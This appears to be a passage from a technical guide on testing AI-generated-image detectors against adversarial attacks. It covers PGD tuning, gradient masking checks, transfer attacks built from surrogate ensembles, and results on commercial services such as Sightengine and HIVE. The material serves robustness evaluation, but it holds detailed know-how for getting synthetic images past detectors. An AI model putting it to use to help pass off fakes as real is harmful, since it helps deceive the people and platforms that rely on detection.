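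Running ten iterations on all 24,000 images with all seven detectors requires about 1.7 million gradient computations. Eddoubi and colleagues report that their ensemble attack took eight hours on a single A100, a graphics processor designed for AI work. If those eight hours covered one budget, a full sweep at the same speed would take about four and a half days per budget.

A tester can halve the sweep's 540 iterations without losing any results. When the step size doesn't depend on the number of iterations, K, a 30-iteration run already contains the 10- and 20-iteration runs. Saving the images at those two points reduces the sweep from 27 runs to nine, and from 540 iterations to 270. This doesn't work with a step size of 2ε/K or with APGD, whose schedule also depends on K.

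Testing one detector with its own gradients takes much less computation. The first pass of the procedure above, with six ratios, two starting points and 100 iterations, takes 1,200 gradient calculations per image. For 500 tuning images, that is 600,000 calculations, which would take about three hours at the average speed implied by RAID. Adding five restarts of two settings on 1,000 final images would take about another five hours. These estimates don't apply to a detector like DIRE, which runs a diffusion model in every iteration.

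If even that takes too much compute, APGD can replace the sweep of step sizes. It still needs enough iterations, and you can check for attacks it missed with a few quick runs of ordinary PGD at different ratios.

Adding more attacks that closely resemble PGD is usually a poor use of the time saved. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends attacks that use substantially different strategies, because iterative FGSM, PGD and the momentum version are unlikely to give very different results. The large gap that Diao and colleagues found between PGD and iterative FGSM is an exception, but a tester would also catch it by including both kinds of starting point.

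Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a huge table of near-duplicates. They ask researchers to report the settings of every attack, especially the number of iterations. The clearest format for a sweep is probably the heatmap that Mosbach and colleagues used, with step size on one axis, iterations on the other and robust accuracy in each cell. Readers can quickly see whether the lowest accuracy is in the middle of the grid or at an edge where the tester stopped too soon.

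## Checking whether a detector is robust or the attack failed

A sweep finds the strongest of the attack settings a tester tried, but they may all fail for the same reason. The usual reason is gradient masking, where adversarial images exist within the budget but the detector's gradients don't lead the attack to them. A masked detector isn't robust, because an attacker who finds those images without using its gradients can still fool it.

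*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences presented at a 2018 machine-learning conference as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. Developers can mask gradients unintentionally, and this can happen in several ways in image detectors.

### Scores that round to 1

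If a detector gives a fake image a logit of 20, the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−20)), which is about 0.000000002 below 1. Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so the computer stores the score as exactly 1.

This turns the factor f − y in the loss gradient into 1 − 1 = 0, so the computed gradient is zero for every pixel value. A signed step then changes nothing. If the attack started from the unaltered image, the next gradient is also zero, and the image is unchanged even after a thousand iterations.

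The image may still be easy to fool. If changes within the budget could lower the logit by 25, from 20 to −5, the score would fall to 0.007. Making the attack lower the logit directly avoids the rounding problem, because the logit's gradient doesn't contain the factor f − y.

Real images are less prone to this. At a logit of −20 the score is about 0.000000002, which 32-bit arithmetic can store because it represents numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1. The slope f − 0 is tiny, but the signed step uses only its sign, which is still correct. An attack can therefore work on photographs but stall on fakes. Some software computes the slope in a way that avoids the rounding, and printing a few gradients will show whether it does.

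*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in another two-class task, deciding whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. It ran PGD with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, on images that the classifiers had labelled correctly. On ResNet-20, the first gradient was exactly zero for all 500 filled bubbles and all 500 empty bubbles. On a smaller network, it was zero for all 500 filled bubbles. It was never zero on a linear classifier.

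Nobody had designed those networks to resist attack. They had learned an easy task so well that their confidence reached the maximum, and a detector with near-perfect results on clean images could easily reach it too. The paper's remedy was a modified DLR loss, which is computed from logits.

### Preparation steps that block the gradient

If a tester can't rewrite a step such as rounding or compression in a differentiable form, they can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a method from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

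Write g for the step that blocks the gradient and f for the rest of the detector. The attack computes the score normally, as f(g(x)). During backpropagation it replaces g with a differentiable stand-in. If g changes the image only slightly, as mild compression does, the stand-in can simply return its input, which gives

gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, measured at g(x)

The stand-in makes each step slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more iterations. It belongs only in the backward pass. In the paper's tests, using it in the forward pass as well made the attack many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

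A stand-in can help even when the true gradient exists. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. One compression model did well against attacks that used its true gradients, but failed against black-box attacks and against BPDA with a small network as the stand-in. Another model held up much better but had a similar weakness at 16/255, where the stand-in's gradients sometimes produced a stronger attack than the true ones.

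### Randomness

Attacking a detector with random steps, such as LaRE², requires averaging the gradient over several draws. Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the random draw and attacking the resulting detector. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the cause, and the attack probably has some other fault.

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) measured the effect of such changes on its defended system, which looks for defects in photographs of objects. At 8/255, ordinary PGD reduced the system's AUROC on one dataset from 0.977 to 0.762, and PGD with a stand-in and averaging over random draws reduced it to 0.671. On another dataset, the adapted attack was slightly weaker, leaving an AUROC of 0.625 compared with 0.618 for ordinary PGD, so a tester should run both.

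The paper treats the weakness of a single-step attack relative to PGD as evidence against gradient masking, but PGD can beat a single-step attack and still be much weaker than an adapted one. On the first dataset, the single-step attack left an AUROC of 0.782. PGD lowered it by two more points, and the adapted attack lowered it by another nine.

### Measuring the slope directly

A tester can check a gradient by nudging the image and seeing whether the loss changes as predicted. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a defence for image classifiers, does this with random directions v of length 1. It compares the slope from backpropagation with

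(L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)) / 2η

for values of η from 0.01 down to 0.0001. The two slopes mostly differed by between 0.001 and 0.01, which the paper takes as a sign that the gradients are informative.

Random directions make this test less sensitive than it seems. In an image with 150,528 values, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. The median gradient in that test had a length of 1.67, so the slope along a random direction would typically be only about 0.004. A difference of 0.001 to 0.01 is therefore small only if it is a relative error. Testing along the gradient as well makes sense because the predicted slope is largest there.

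The measured and computed slopes can also agree because both are zero, for example when the score rounds to 1 after a small step in either direction from the image. The comparison is therefore useful only alongside the size of the gradient. Even a correct gradient describes only how the score responds to very small changes in the image, and following it may still lead the attack to a point where it can make no further progress.

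### Warning signs

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) introduced automatic checks for several common attack failures. The table combines these with the checks in Carlini and colleagues and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

| Warning sign | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is exactly zero | Saturated score or blocked step | Attack the logit, or use a stand-in |
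| Tiny random changes make the loss jump | Randomness or a rough loss | Average over draws or nearby points |
| One step works better than many | The attack overshoots or gets stuck | Smaller steps, another loss |
| A larger budget lowers the success rate | Poor settings or masking | Start from the smaller budget's result |
| An unlimited budget still fails on some images | A bug or a flat region of the loss | Check the code, change the loss |
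| Transfer, queries or random noise fool images that the white-box attack missed | Masking | Examine those images, start from the successful ones |
| The loss is still improving at the end | Too few iterations or too small a step | Double the iterations |
| An earlier image fooled the detector but the final one doesn't | The code returns the last image | Save the best one |
| The attack fools the stand-in but not the detector | A poor stand-in | Include the missing steps |

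Before running the full attack, Pintor and colleagues recommend checking a small random set of images for zero gradients and an unstable loss. To test stability, they try 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of each image and flag the loss as unstable if it changes by 10% or more on average. After the attack, they check whether it saved the best image, whether it had finished, and whether it fooled the real detector as well as any stand-in. If these checks pass and the attack still fails, they remove the limit on how much it can change the image and try again.

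The unlimited-budget test is especially useful for detectors because the correct result is known in advance. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image, real or fake, into the same flat grey. A detector without randomness must give them all the same score, so a perfect attack on both classes would reduce the AUROC to 0.5 or less. If the measured AUROC is 0.7, the attack has failed, however good the detector is. With no limit at all, the attacker could replace each fake with a photograph that the detector labels "real", so the success rate should be 100%.

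To decide whether an attack has finished, Pintor and colleagues record the best loss so far at each iteration and calculate

improvement over the last 10 iterations / improvement over the whole run

They flag a ratio of 1% or more. In a ten-iteration attack like RAID's, the last ten iterations are the whole run, so the ratio is always 100% if the attack made any progress. A tester would need a longer run or a window shorter than ten iterations.

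In 2021, Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) had the problem of returning the last image. A tester with an older copy of any of these should check which image it returns.

Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least one gradient-free attack that uses the detector's scores and one that uses only its verdict. A score-based attack can get stuck on the same saturated scores as PGD, because small changes to the image leave the rounded score at 1. A verdict-based attack avoids this but may need more than 100,000 queries per image. They also suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. None of these methods should often succeed where a good white-box attack fails, and the comparison has to be made image by image.

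Passing every check doesn't prove that a detector is robust. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could satisfy every item on their list, while some of the strongest defences don't. Bad evaluations also continued after the list was published. Pintor and colleagues note that 13 later defences turned out to be less robust than claimed.

### The odd result for RINE

RAID's white-box results for RINE set off two of these alarms. The relative AUROC drop that Eddoubi and colleagues measured shrinks as the budget grows, and attacks that never used RINE's gradients overtake the white-box one:

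| Attack on RINE | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD | 96.1% | 93.7% | 91.6% |
| PGD computed on the CLIP version of DRCT | 95.2% | 95.4% | 98.7% |
| PGD computed on the other six detectors | 89.1% | 94.3% | 98.5% |
| Common Weakness Attack on the other six | 98.8% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

RINE's AUROC rose by 0.04 between the smallest and largest budgets. This is unlikely to be chance, because the standard error for a test set of this size is roughly 0.005 or less.

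Eddoubi and colleagues don't discuss the pattern, so any explanation has to be inferred from their tables. The most plausible one is that the white-box attack was too weak. Its settings were tuned for average transfer, and there is no reason to expect them to suit RINE's own gradients. The attack also used cross-entropy loss, started only from the unaltered image, and returned the last image instead of the best.

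It's harder to tell which of these was the cause. Saturated scores can't explain the trend by themselves, because an image with a zero gradient at the start would remain unchanged at every budget. The step size grew from 0.01 at 8/255 to 0.03 at the larger budgets, which could account for the first decline. The ConvNeXt version of DRCT shows a similar dip, with drops of 99.2%, 96.9% and 99.2%. But RINE's result declined again between 16/255 and 32/255, where the step size didn't change. CLIP isn't the obstacle, since white-box attacks on the two other CLIP-based detectors reached 100% at every budget.

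A tester can fix the pattern without knowing its cause. If the 16/255 attack starts from the best image found at 8/255 and saves the best image throughout, it will do at least as well as the 8/255 attack. The images from the Common Weakness Attack are also within the budget, so a white-box attack can start from them in the same way and do at least as well as that transfer attack.

In an appendix to an October 2026 paper, Awad and colleagues report a white-box PGD attack at 16/255 on four detectors, using fakes from five generators. Recall fell to zero on every generator for three of the detectors. RINE was again the exception, and its recall varied by generator. Average recall over all 20 detector-generator combinations was 2.9%, so RINE still caught about 11.6% of the fakes on average.

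Awad and colleagues see this as further evidence that such attacks depend on the pairing of detector and generator, but RAID's tables suggest that PGD may be working badly on RINE. The question is open because the two papers may have used different trained versions of the detector, and the appendix gives the budget but no step size or number of iterations. A stronger attack is needed before crediting RINE with some robustness.

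### Do many detectors mask their gradients?

Diao and colleagues conclude that many detectors rely on gradient masking and that a random start easily gets around it. Their main evidence is the gap between I-FGSM and PGD, which by their account differ only in PGD's random start. On ProGAN images, the random start raised the success rate from 52.1% to 78.3% on Wang's design, which they call CNNSpot, and from 75.4% to 97.6% on MobileNet. Their other white-box tests show the same effect:

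| Detector and source of the fakes | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's design, ProGAN | 52.1% | 52.1% | 78.3% |
| MobileNet, ProGAN | 75.4% | 75.4% | 97.6% |
| Wang's design, Stable Diffusion | 78.3% | 78.3% | 99.3% |
| MobileNet, Stable Diffusion | 58.9% | 59.0% | 97.1% |
| Wang's design, StyleGAN2 faces | 67.5% | 67.5% | 100% |
| MobileNet, StyleGAN2 faces | 60.4% | 60.4% | 100% |

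PGD's advantage is between 21 and 40 percentage points in every row, so the effect is real. The explanation needs more care.

Diao and colleagues plotted the loss gradient on Wang's design, using 500 attacked images for each method. Most of the values were close to zero after I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, but they were larger when MI-FGSM was given a random start. They regard this as a formal demonstration of gradient masking.

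But the plots show images after the attack, and the loss gradient contains the factor f − y. When an attack fails, the detector is still confident in the right answer, so this factor is close to zero and the gradient is small, whereas after a successful attack the factor is close to 1 in size. I-FGSM failed more often, so its images would have smaller gradients whatever had caused the failures. Plotting the gradient of the logit at the unaltered images would avoid this circularity.

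The MI-FGSM column is better evidence. Momentum changes the steps an attack takes, so the two methods would normally fool at least slightly different numbers of images, but their success rates match to within 0.1 points in every row. This would happen if some images had a gradient of exactly zero at the start, because neither method could change those images and both would fool the rest.

That points to saturated scores. The I-FGSM success rates, all above 50%, also fit this explanation. If the rounding affects only fakes, and about half of the test images are fake, it can stall the attack on no more than about half of the images. Separate success rates for real and fake images would test this, but Diao and colleagues don't give them for I-FGSM.

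Two other attacks in their tests show that most of the missed images were vulnerable. S²I applies random noise and frequency changes to the image before computing each gradient, while SSAH targets the network's internal representation of the image instead of its output. Each succeeded on 97.8% of the ProGAN test images for Wang's design. PGD succeeded on 78.3%, so its random start solved only part of the problem. On the StyleGAN2 faces, S²I images computed on MobileNet fooled Wang's design 82.8% of the time, compared with 67.5% for I-FGSM using the detector's own gradients. A routine comparison with a transfer attack would have shown that the white-box test was weak.

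The claim about "many detectors" goes further than this evidence, because the white-box comparison covers two network designs and the plots cover only one. RAID also contains a counterexample. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked their retrained version of Wang's detector, starting from the unaltered image and using cross-entropy, and its AUROC fell to 0.00 at all three budgets. If even a tenth of the fakes had been stuck at a score of exactly 1, no real image could have outscored them, and the AUROC would have been at least 0.05. Whether Wang's design masks its gradients therefore seems to depend on its training.

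A few short runs could show why I-FGSM did worse than PGD. Counting the images with a gradient of exactly zero would test for saturation directly. If saturation is the cause, I-FGSM should do nearly as well as PGD once it attacks the logit. Diao and colleagues also had no noise-only control, so the random start might have fooled the detector on some images before PGD took a step. If noise alone has little effect and I-FGSM still does worse on the logit, the gradients near the original images are misleading rather than zero, and the tester will need random starts whichever loss the attack uses.

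## Testing with attacks made on other detectors

A transfer attack uses only surrogates, so it needs no access to the detector under test. This makes it practical for testing commercial detectors and useful for checking any detector whose own gradients may be misleading. But the result depends so much on the surrogates that a poor choice can make almost any detector look robust.

### Why an attack on one detector can fool another

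Each PGD step moves a pixel value according to the sign of the surrogate's slope. The step helps the attacker if the target's slope has the same sign, and backfires if it has the opposite one. If the target's slopes are all about the same size and the signs agree for a share p of the pixel values, then for small changes

drop in the target's score ≈ (2p − 1) × drop from an attack using the target's own gradients

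In the earlier example with slopes of 0.0001 and a budget of 8/255, an attacker with full access could lower the score by about 0.62. If the surrogate has the right sign for only 60% of the values, the attack still lowers the score by about 0.12, which is more than 100 times the typical effect of random noise.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that transfer depends on how closely the surrogate's gradients align with the target's, how vulnerable the target itself is, and how stable the surrogate's loss is. An irregular loss can trap the attack at a point that fools only the surrogate. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) measured gradient alignment between object classifiers and found that both alignment and attack success were high when the classifiers had trained on data altered in the same way.

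Two image detectors are more likely to have similar gradients if they rely on the same kind of detail. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (De Rosa, Guillaro et al., 2024) compared four convolutional detectors with four built on CLIP, all trained on the same dataset. The attacks used 1,000 photographs and 1,000 images from latent diffusion models. PGD succeeded every time when it used the gradients of the detector being tested. When attacks made on one family were tested on the other, success rates stayed below 46% at the lower attack strength and 64% at the higher one.

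The attacks on convolutional detectors mostly changed fine detail, while those on CLIP detectors mostly changed coarser patterns. When De Rosa and colleagues filtered out fine detail, a CLIP detector performed best with a filter that removed information the convolutional detector still needed. An attack on one type of detector may therefore barely change the information the other type uses.

Architecture is only a rough guide to whether an attack made on one detector will fool another. Diao and colleagues found that Wang's convolutional design is sensitive to much the same frequencies as Swin, a transformer, but overlaps less with ViT, another transformer. Their attack, computed on Wang's design, fooled Swin on 94.8% of the ProGAN test images and ViT on 51.5%.

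A strong white-box attack can also transfer very poorly to other detectors. SSAH fooled Wang's design on nearly all of those images, but it fooled the other seven detectors on an average of only 1.4% of them.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

An attacker who doesn't know the target can attack several surrogates together. With M surrogates f₁ to f_M, the usual method is to average their losses:

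maximise (1/M) × [L(f₁(x + δ), y) + … + L(f_M(x + δ), y)]

subject to the same limits on δ as before. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, compare this to training a network on more examples. An attack that has to fool many detectors is less likely to rely on the quirks of one.

A made-up example shows how much averaging several surrogates can help. Suppose each detector's slope for a pixel value is the sum of a part common to all detectors and a part of its own, and both parts follow the same normal distribution around zero. A step computed on one surrogate then has half the effect on the target of a step computed from the target's own gradients. Averaging six surrogates raises this to about 65%, because the surrogates' individual parts partly cancel. Adding more can't raise it above 71%, because the target's individual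 part remains unknown.

Averaging can also go wrong because the factor f − y in the cross-entropy gradient gives the surrogates unequal weight. Suppose one surrogate gives a fake a score of 0.05 and another gives it 0.95. The factors are −0.95 and −0.05, so the surrogate that is already fooled gets 19 times the weight of the one that isn't. Averaging the logits before computing the loss avoids this, but then a surrogate with unusually large logits can dominate.

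Diao and colleagues found that the wrong mix of surrogates can ruin an attack. They attacked three surrogates at a time and tested the images on a detector built from DenseNet, another convolutional network:

| Surrogates | Success rate on the DenseNet detector |
|---|---|
| Wang's design, MobileNet, EfficientNet | 45.4% |
| Wang's design, MobileNet, ViT | 58.6% |
| Wang's design, ViT, DCTA (a frequency-based detector) | 6.3% |

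The last attack used the gradients of both its surrogates, DCTA and Wang's design, but it fooled DCTA on 72.9% of images and Wang's design on only 9.7%. Diao and colleagues suspect that the decision boundaries of frequency-based detectors are too different for averaging to work. DCTA may also have dominated the average. A tester should check that an attack fools each surrogate before treating its failure on the target as evidence that the target is robust.

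### How RAID's images were made

Computing such attacks takes expertise and hardware, so Eddoubi and colleagues released a ready-made set. They started with 4,800 real images from the web and used their captions as prompts for four generators (Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 and XL, and DeepFloyd IF), which produced 19,200 fakes. They matched each fake's file format and compression to those of the corresponding real image, which reduces the risk that a detector tells real images from fakes by these properties alone.

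They then attacked all 24,000 images with PGD, APGD and the Common Weakness Attack, each at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, producing 216,000 adversarial images. The surrogates were UnivFD, RINE, both versions of DRCT, Corvi, Wang's detector and LaDeDa.

The released images were made using the gradients of all seven surrogate detectors, so they test transfer only to other detectors. To test transfer to each of the seven, Eddoubi and colleagues attacked 5,000 images separately for each detector, using the other six as surrogates. Someone who has slightly modified one of the seven should also attack images using only the other six, because the released images may amount to nearly a white-box attack on the modified version.

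### Transfer within and between families

The next table gives the relative AUROC drop for PGD at 16/255. Each row is a source of attacks and each column is a target.

| Attack computed on | UnivFD | RINE | DRCT, CLIP | Corvi | Wang | DRCT, ConvNeXt | LaDeDa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | – | 92.4% | 95.3% | 4.2% | 5.5% | 21.6% | 28.6% |
| RINE | 77.6% | – | 89.3% | 4.4% | 3.8% | 52.4% | 31.8% |
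| DRCT, CLIP | 91.6% | 95.4% | – | 3.6% | 4.3% | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| Corvi | 9.9% | 41.4% | 7.5% | – | 99.3% | 90.8% | 59.4% |
| Wang | 7.3% | 35.2% | 2.2% | 93.3% | – | 65.9% | 56.5% |
| DRCT, ConvNeXt | 3.4% | 26.9% | 17.0% | 7.7% | 3.6% | – | 34.5% |
| LaDeDa | 4.3% | 18.5% | 0.6% | 7.6% | 4.2% | 5.9% | – |
| The other six together | 86.5% | 94.3% | 97.6% | 87.0% | 73.5% | 78.2% | 54.7% |

Attacks computed on one CLIP detector reduce the AUROC of the other CLIP detectors by at least 77.6%, but reduce the AUROC of the Corvi and Wang detectors by at most 5.5%. This fits the earlier finding by De Rosa and colleagues. Attacks computed on six surrogate detectors together work on every target, reducing AUROC by between 54.7% and 97.6%.

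Attacks can transfer well from one detector to another but poorly in the other direction. Attacks computed on Corvi reduce the ConvNeXt detector's AUROC by 90.8%, but attacks computed on the ConvNeXt detector reduce Corvi's by only 7.7%. Mavali and colleagues found the same imbalance at 8/255 with different images and partly different training data. Even if one detector is a good surrogate for another, a tester can't assume the reverse is true.

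The two papers disagree about how well attacks transfer to Wang's detector. De Rosa and colleagues found that attacks on designs like Corvi's, which don't shrink the image in the first layer, transferred poorly to Wang's, which does. In RAID, such attacks transfer almost perfectly. Each group trained both designs on the same data, so a difference in training data between surrogate and target can't explain the disagreement. The tests also differ in their images, attack norm and measure of success, and nobody has isolated which of these matters.

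For six of the seven targets, attacks made on the best single surrogate were also more effective than attacks made on an ensemble of the other six detectors. Attacks made on Corvi alone reduced the AUROC of Wang's detector by 99.3%, compared with 73.5% for the ensemble. The ensemble was more effective only against the CLIP version of DRCT. An attacker who doesn't know the target can't pick the best surrogate in advance, so the ensemble tests that case more realistically. A tester looking for the worst case should run both the ensemble and the single-surrogate attacks.

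Eddoubi and colleagues also attacked 200 images from each of 11 other generators. At 16/255, the leave-one-out ensemble lowered the seven detectors' AUROC by 39.8% to 97.1%, so the result isn't specific to the four generators in RAID.

### How the choice of pool changes the verdict

Mavali and colleagues used only four detectors, with an average clean AUROC of 0.875. PGD computed on one surrogate reduced it to 0.488, while PGD computed on the three detectors other than the target reduced it to 0.140. (Their main summary table has 0.001 for the second figure, but the text and the dataset-by-dataset results both give 0.140.)

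The average of 0.488 includes results as different as 0.007, for attacks made on Corvi and tested on the ConvNeXt detector, and 0.805, for attacks made on the ConvNeXt detector and tested on UnivFD. It is a poor guide to the result for any particular surrogate.

Corvi withstood the three-surrogate attack best, with its AUROC falling 41% to 0.503. In RAID, the equivalent drop at the same budget was 73.4%. One likely reason for the difference is that RAID's pool includes Wang's detector, which is closely related to Corvi, while the pool used by Mavali and colleagues contains only a ConvNeXt network and two CLIP detectors. Corvi may have seemed more robust partly because none of those three surrogates closely resembled it.

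In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) studied this question with detectors of manipulated and generated faces. They built 60 detectors by combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They made adversarial versions of 2,000 fakes against each detector, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested these images on all the others.

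They then compared pairs that shared a given trait with pairs that did not, matching them on other relevant traits. With a version of AutoAttack adapted to two classes, sharing the exact network design raised the success rate by 22.3 percentage points. With a second attack, which averages its gradients over small random rotations, shifts and other transformations, the largest effects came from sharing pretraining (21.3 points) and training data (19.0 points). A surrogate meant to provide a demanding test should therefore match the target's pretraining and training data as well as its architecture.

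Averaged over surrogates, the two attacks succeeded on only 7.2% and 19.5% of fakes. But Mamede and colleagues found that 64.5% of fakes got past a detector in at least one attacked version, even after they excluded surrogates that shared the target's network design or had trained on all of its fakes.

The first two figures understate the danger from a well-chosen surrogate, but 64.5% is a worst case. The rules allow 30 or 40 surrogates for each target, so with two attacks on each surrogate, every fake has 60 or 80 chances to evade the target.

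### Detectors that took no part in making the attack

Eddoubi and colleagues tested RAID's released PGD images on five recent detectors that other researchers had trained. These are the results at 16/255:

| Detector | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Relative AUROC drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 | 20.0% |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 | 22.1% |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 | 24.9% |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 | 62.9% |
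| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 | 81.1% |

OmniAID and DDA end up with an inverted ranking, which ordinary damage is very unlikely to cause. The other three results are harder to interpret. Effort has the smallest relative drop, but that doesn't make it the most robust of the five, because it started only 0.20 above chance and lost 0.14 of that.

Random noise may also account for part of the smaller drops. In RAID's sweep, noise alone lowered AUROC by 9.8% to 15.9%. Eddoubi and colleagues also trained four simple classifiers on top of existing vision networks. Three lost between 12.6% and 14.7% at 16/255, which noise alone might have caused. The fourth, built on CoDE, a network trained to detect AI-generated images, lost 27.7%.

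The noise control used different detectors, so it can't show how much of these drops is due to noise. Running noisy copies of the same images through each new detector would measure this with little extra work. Without that test, a drop of about 15% is weak evidence that an attack has transferred.

### Choosing the attack

The Common Weakness Attack (CWA) tries to find changes that will also work on detectors outside the pool. Chen, Zhang and colleagues start from the fact that each model has its own best attacked image, or optimum, somewhere near the current one. If the target's optimum is a distance d away and the loss curves with strength H around it, the attack falls short of the best possible loss by roughly

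½ × H × d²

A good transfer attack should therefore end up where the loss is flat (small H) and close to the optima of all the surrogates (small d). CWA aims for both in each iteration:

1. It takes a step in the wrong direction, which makes the attack worse, and computes the next gradient from there. This steers it away from narrow peaks.
2. It takes a small step on each surrogate in turn, starting each step where the previous one ended. This favours directions on which the surrogates agree.
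3. It combines these moves into one larger step, with momentum.

The theory assumes that curvature and distance are unrelated, which may not be true of real detectors. In RAID, however, CWA was clearly the strongest of the three attacks at the smaller budgets. The table shows the relative AUROC drop in the leave-one-out tests, averaged over the seven detectors.

| Attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
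|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 70.6% | 81.7% | 88.7% |
| APGD | 72.0% | 83.2% | 89.9% |
| CWA | 85.7% | 89.6% | 89.5% |

At 8/255 and 16/255, CWA beat PGD on all seven targets. The largest gain was on Wang's detector at 8/255, where the drop was 53.8% with PGD and 93.7% with CWA. A tester who used only PGD at that budget would have considerably overestimated this detector's robustness.

At 32/255, PGD did better on three of the seven. CWA's result on UnivFD got worse as the budget grew, from 90.6% to 87.5% and then 70.9%, which suggests poor settings at the largest budget. Eddoubi and colleagues gave all three attacks the step sizes they had tuned for PGD, so tuning CWA separately might restore its lead.

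*TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025), a benchmark from outside image detection, compared attacks that use several surrogates, including CWA. According to Eddoubi and colleagues, two of whom co-authored that paper, simply averaging the losses did at least as well in that comparison as the more complex methods. Eddoubi and colleagues' own results agree with this only at 32/255.

*TransferBench* also argues that earlier tests made such attacks look more effective than they are by using convenient surrogates and weak targets. It covers 16 scenarios that vary how similar the surrogates are and whether the target has a defence, and existing methods failed to transfer in the harder ones. Querying the target to refine an attack brought little or no benefit, despite the claims of the methods' developers. An attack that has worked well elsewhere may therefore be a weak test of a hardened detector.

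### Compression and resizing after the attack

A transfer attack often also has to survive a platform's image processing. Mavali and colleagues tested two levels of processing. Medium processing shrinks the image to 75% of its size and applies JPEG compression at quality 50, roughly what social media platforms do. Severe processing adds blur and noise, shrinks the image to half its size and compresses it at quality 20.

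The table gives the average AUROC at a budget of 8/255. It uses the paper's results for each dataset, which differ from the paper's summary table for every attack except PGD on one surrogate.

| Attack | No processing | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
| PGD, one surrogate | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.565 |
| PGD, three surrogates | 0.140 | 0.427 | 0.540 |
| Three surrogates, random transformations | 0.020 | 0.087 | 0.435 |
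| One fixed pattern for all images | 0.368 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| Queries to the target | 0.649 | 0.645 | 0.571 |

Comparing AUROCs within each column shows the attack's effect at a given level of processing. After severe processing, the AUROC is 0.540 under the three-surrogate PGD attack and 0.666 on unattacked images, so most of the fall from 0.875 comes from the processing. After medium processing, the attack makes a large difference, lowering the AUROC from 0.801 to 0.427.

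The attack with random transformations survives processing best, probably because it resizes the image at each step and so can't depend on exact pixel positions. After severe processing, the AUROC against this attack is 0.282 in the summary table but averages 0.435 in the detailed results, so severe processing undoes more of the attack than the summary table indicates.

Eddoubi and colleagues also processed the images from their leave-one-out attacks. These are the relative AUROC drops at 16/255:

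| Processing | Three CLIP detectors | Corvi, Wang and DRCT (ConvNeXt) | LaDeDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% to 97.6% | 73.5% to 87.0% | 54.7% |
| Horizontal flip, half the time | 78.6% to 94.1% | 72.6% to 86.4% | 54.2% |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 45.2% to 67.2% | 72.8% to 83.2% | 55.6% |
| Random 64-by-64 crop, enlarged | 22.7% to 42.6% | 34.7% to 43.7% | 7.7% |
| Shrinking to 64 by 64, then enlarging | 4.4% to 52.5% | 27.4% to 60.9% | 3.2% |

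JPEG compression weakens the attacks on CLIP detectors but hardly affects those on the other detectors. This is surprising because compression mainly removes fine detail, which convolutional detectors depend on more than CLIP detectors do. But the compressed attack images are compared with clean images that were not compressed, so the drops in performance include any harm from compression itself. Compression may disrupt some of the attack on the convolutional detectors while also damaging the evidence they need. Compressing the clean images in the same way would separate the two effects.

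The images in RAID also weren't designed to keep fooling detectors after processing. Even if a detector regains its accuracy on them once a platform has compressed them, it may still fail against an attack designed to withstand compression.

### Commercial detectors

Transfer attacks have also fooled commercial services, though the tests are small. Eddoubi and colleagues submitted 50 real images, 50 fakes and attacked versions of the same fakes to Sightengine and HIVE. Sightengine caught 33 fakes before the attack and none afterwards, so its true detection rate on attacked images like these is probably below 6%. HIVE caught 30 before and 22 afterwards. Both services labelled all 50 real images correctly.

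Mavali and colleagues tested HIVE on 200 images from two datasets, and its average AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.766 under attack. It fell from 1.000 to 0.738 on one dataset and from 0.978 to 0.794 on the other. With about 50 images of each class per dataset, the difference between 0.738 and 0.794 could easily be chance, but the overall fall is too large for that. HIVE's team confirmed the results after the researchers disclosed them.

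The published results include no copies with matched random noise. This omission matters for commercial services because ordinary edits alone can make them miss many more fakes. Succinct Labs' *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) tested seven commercial detectors on images before and after combinations of common edits such as blur, cropping and compression. It calls these edits adversarial, but they use no gradients. The three most accurate detectors caught 98%, 90% and 90% of the fakes before editing, and 36%, 11% and 13% after. Succinct Labs has an interest in the outcome because it advocates cryptographic proof of where images come from as an alternative to detectors, though it has published its data.

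Services can also change their models without notice. A report on a commercial detector should include the test dates and, if the service discloses it, the model version.

### What a pass or a failure shows

A robustness claim covers every change to an image within a given budget, including the adversarial changes in a transfer set. If a detector fails on the images in that set, the claim is false. This holds even if random noise would have done the same damage, because the claim also covers noise within the budget. The noise control is needed only to show that the attack transferred.

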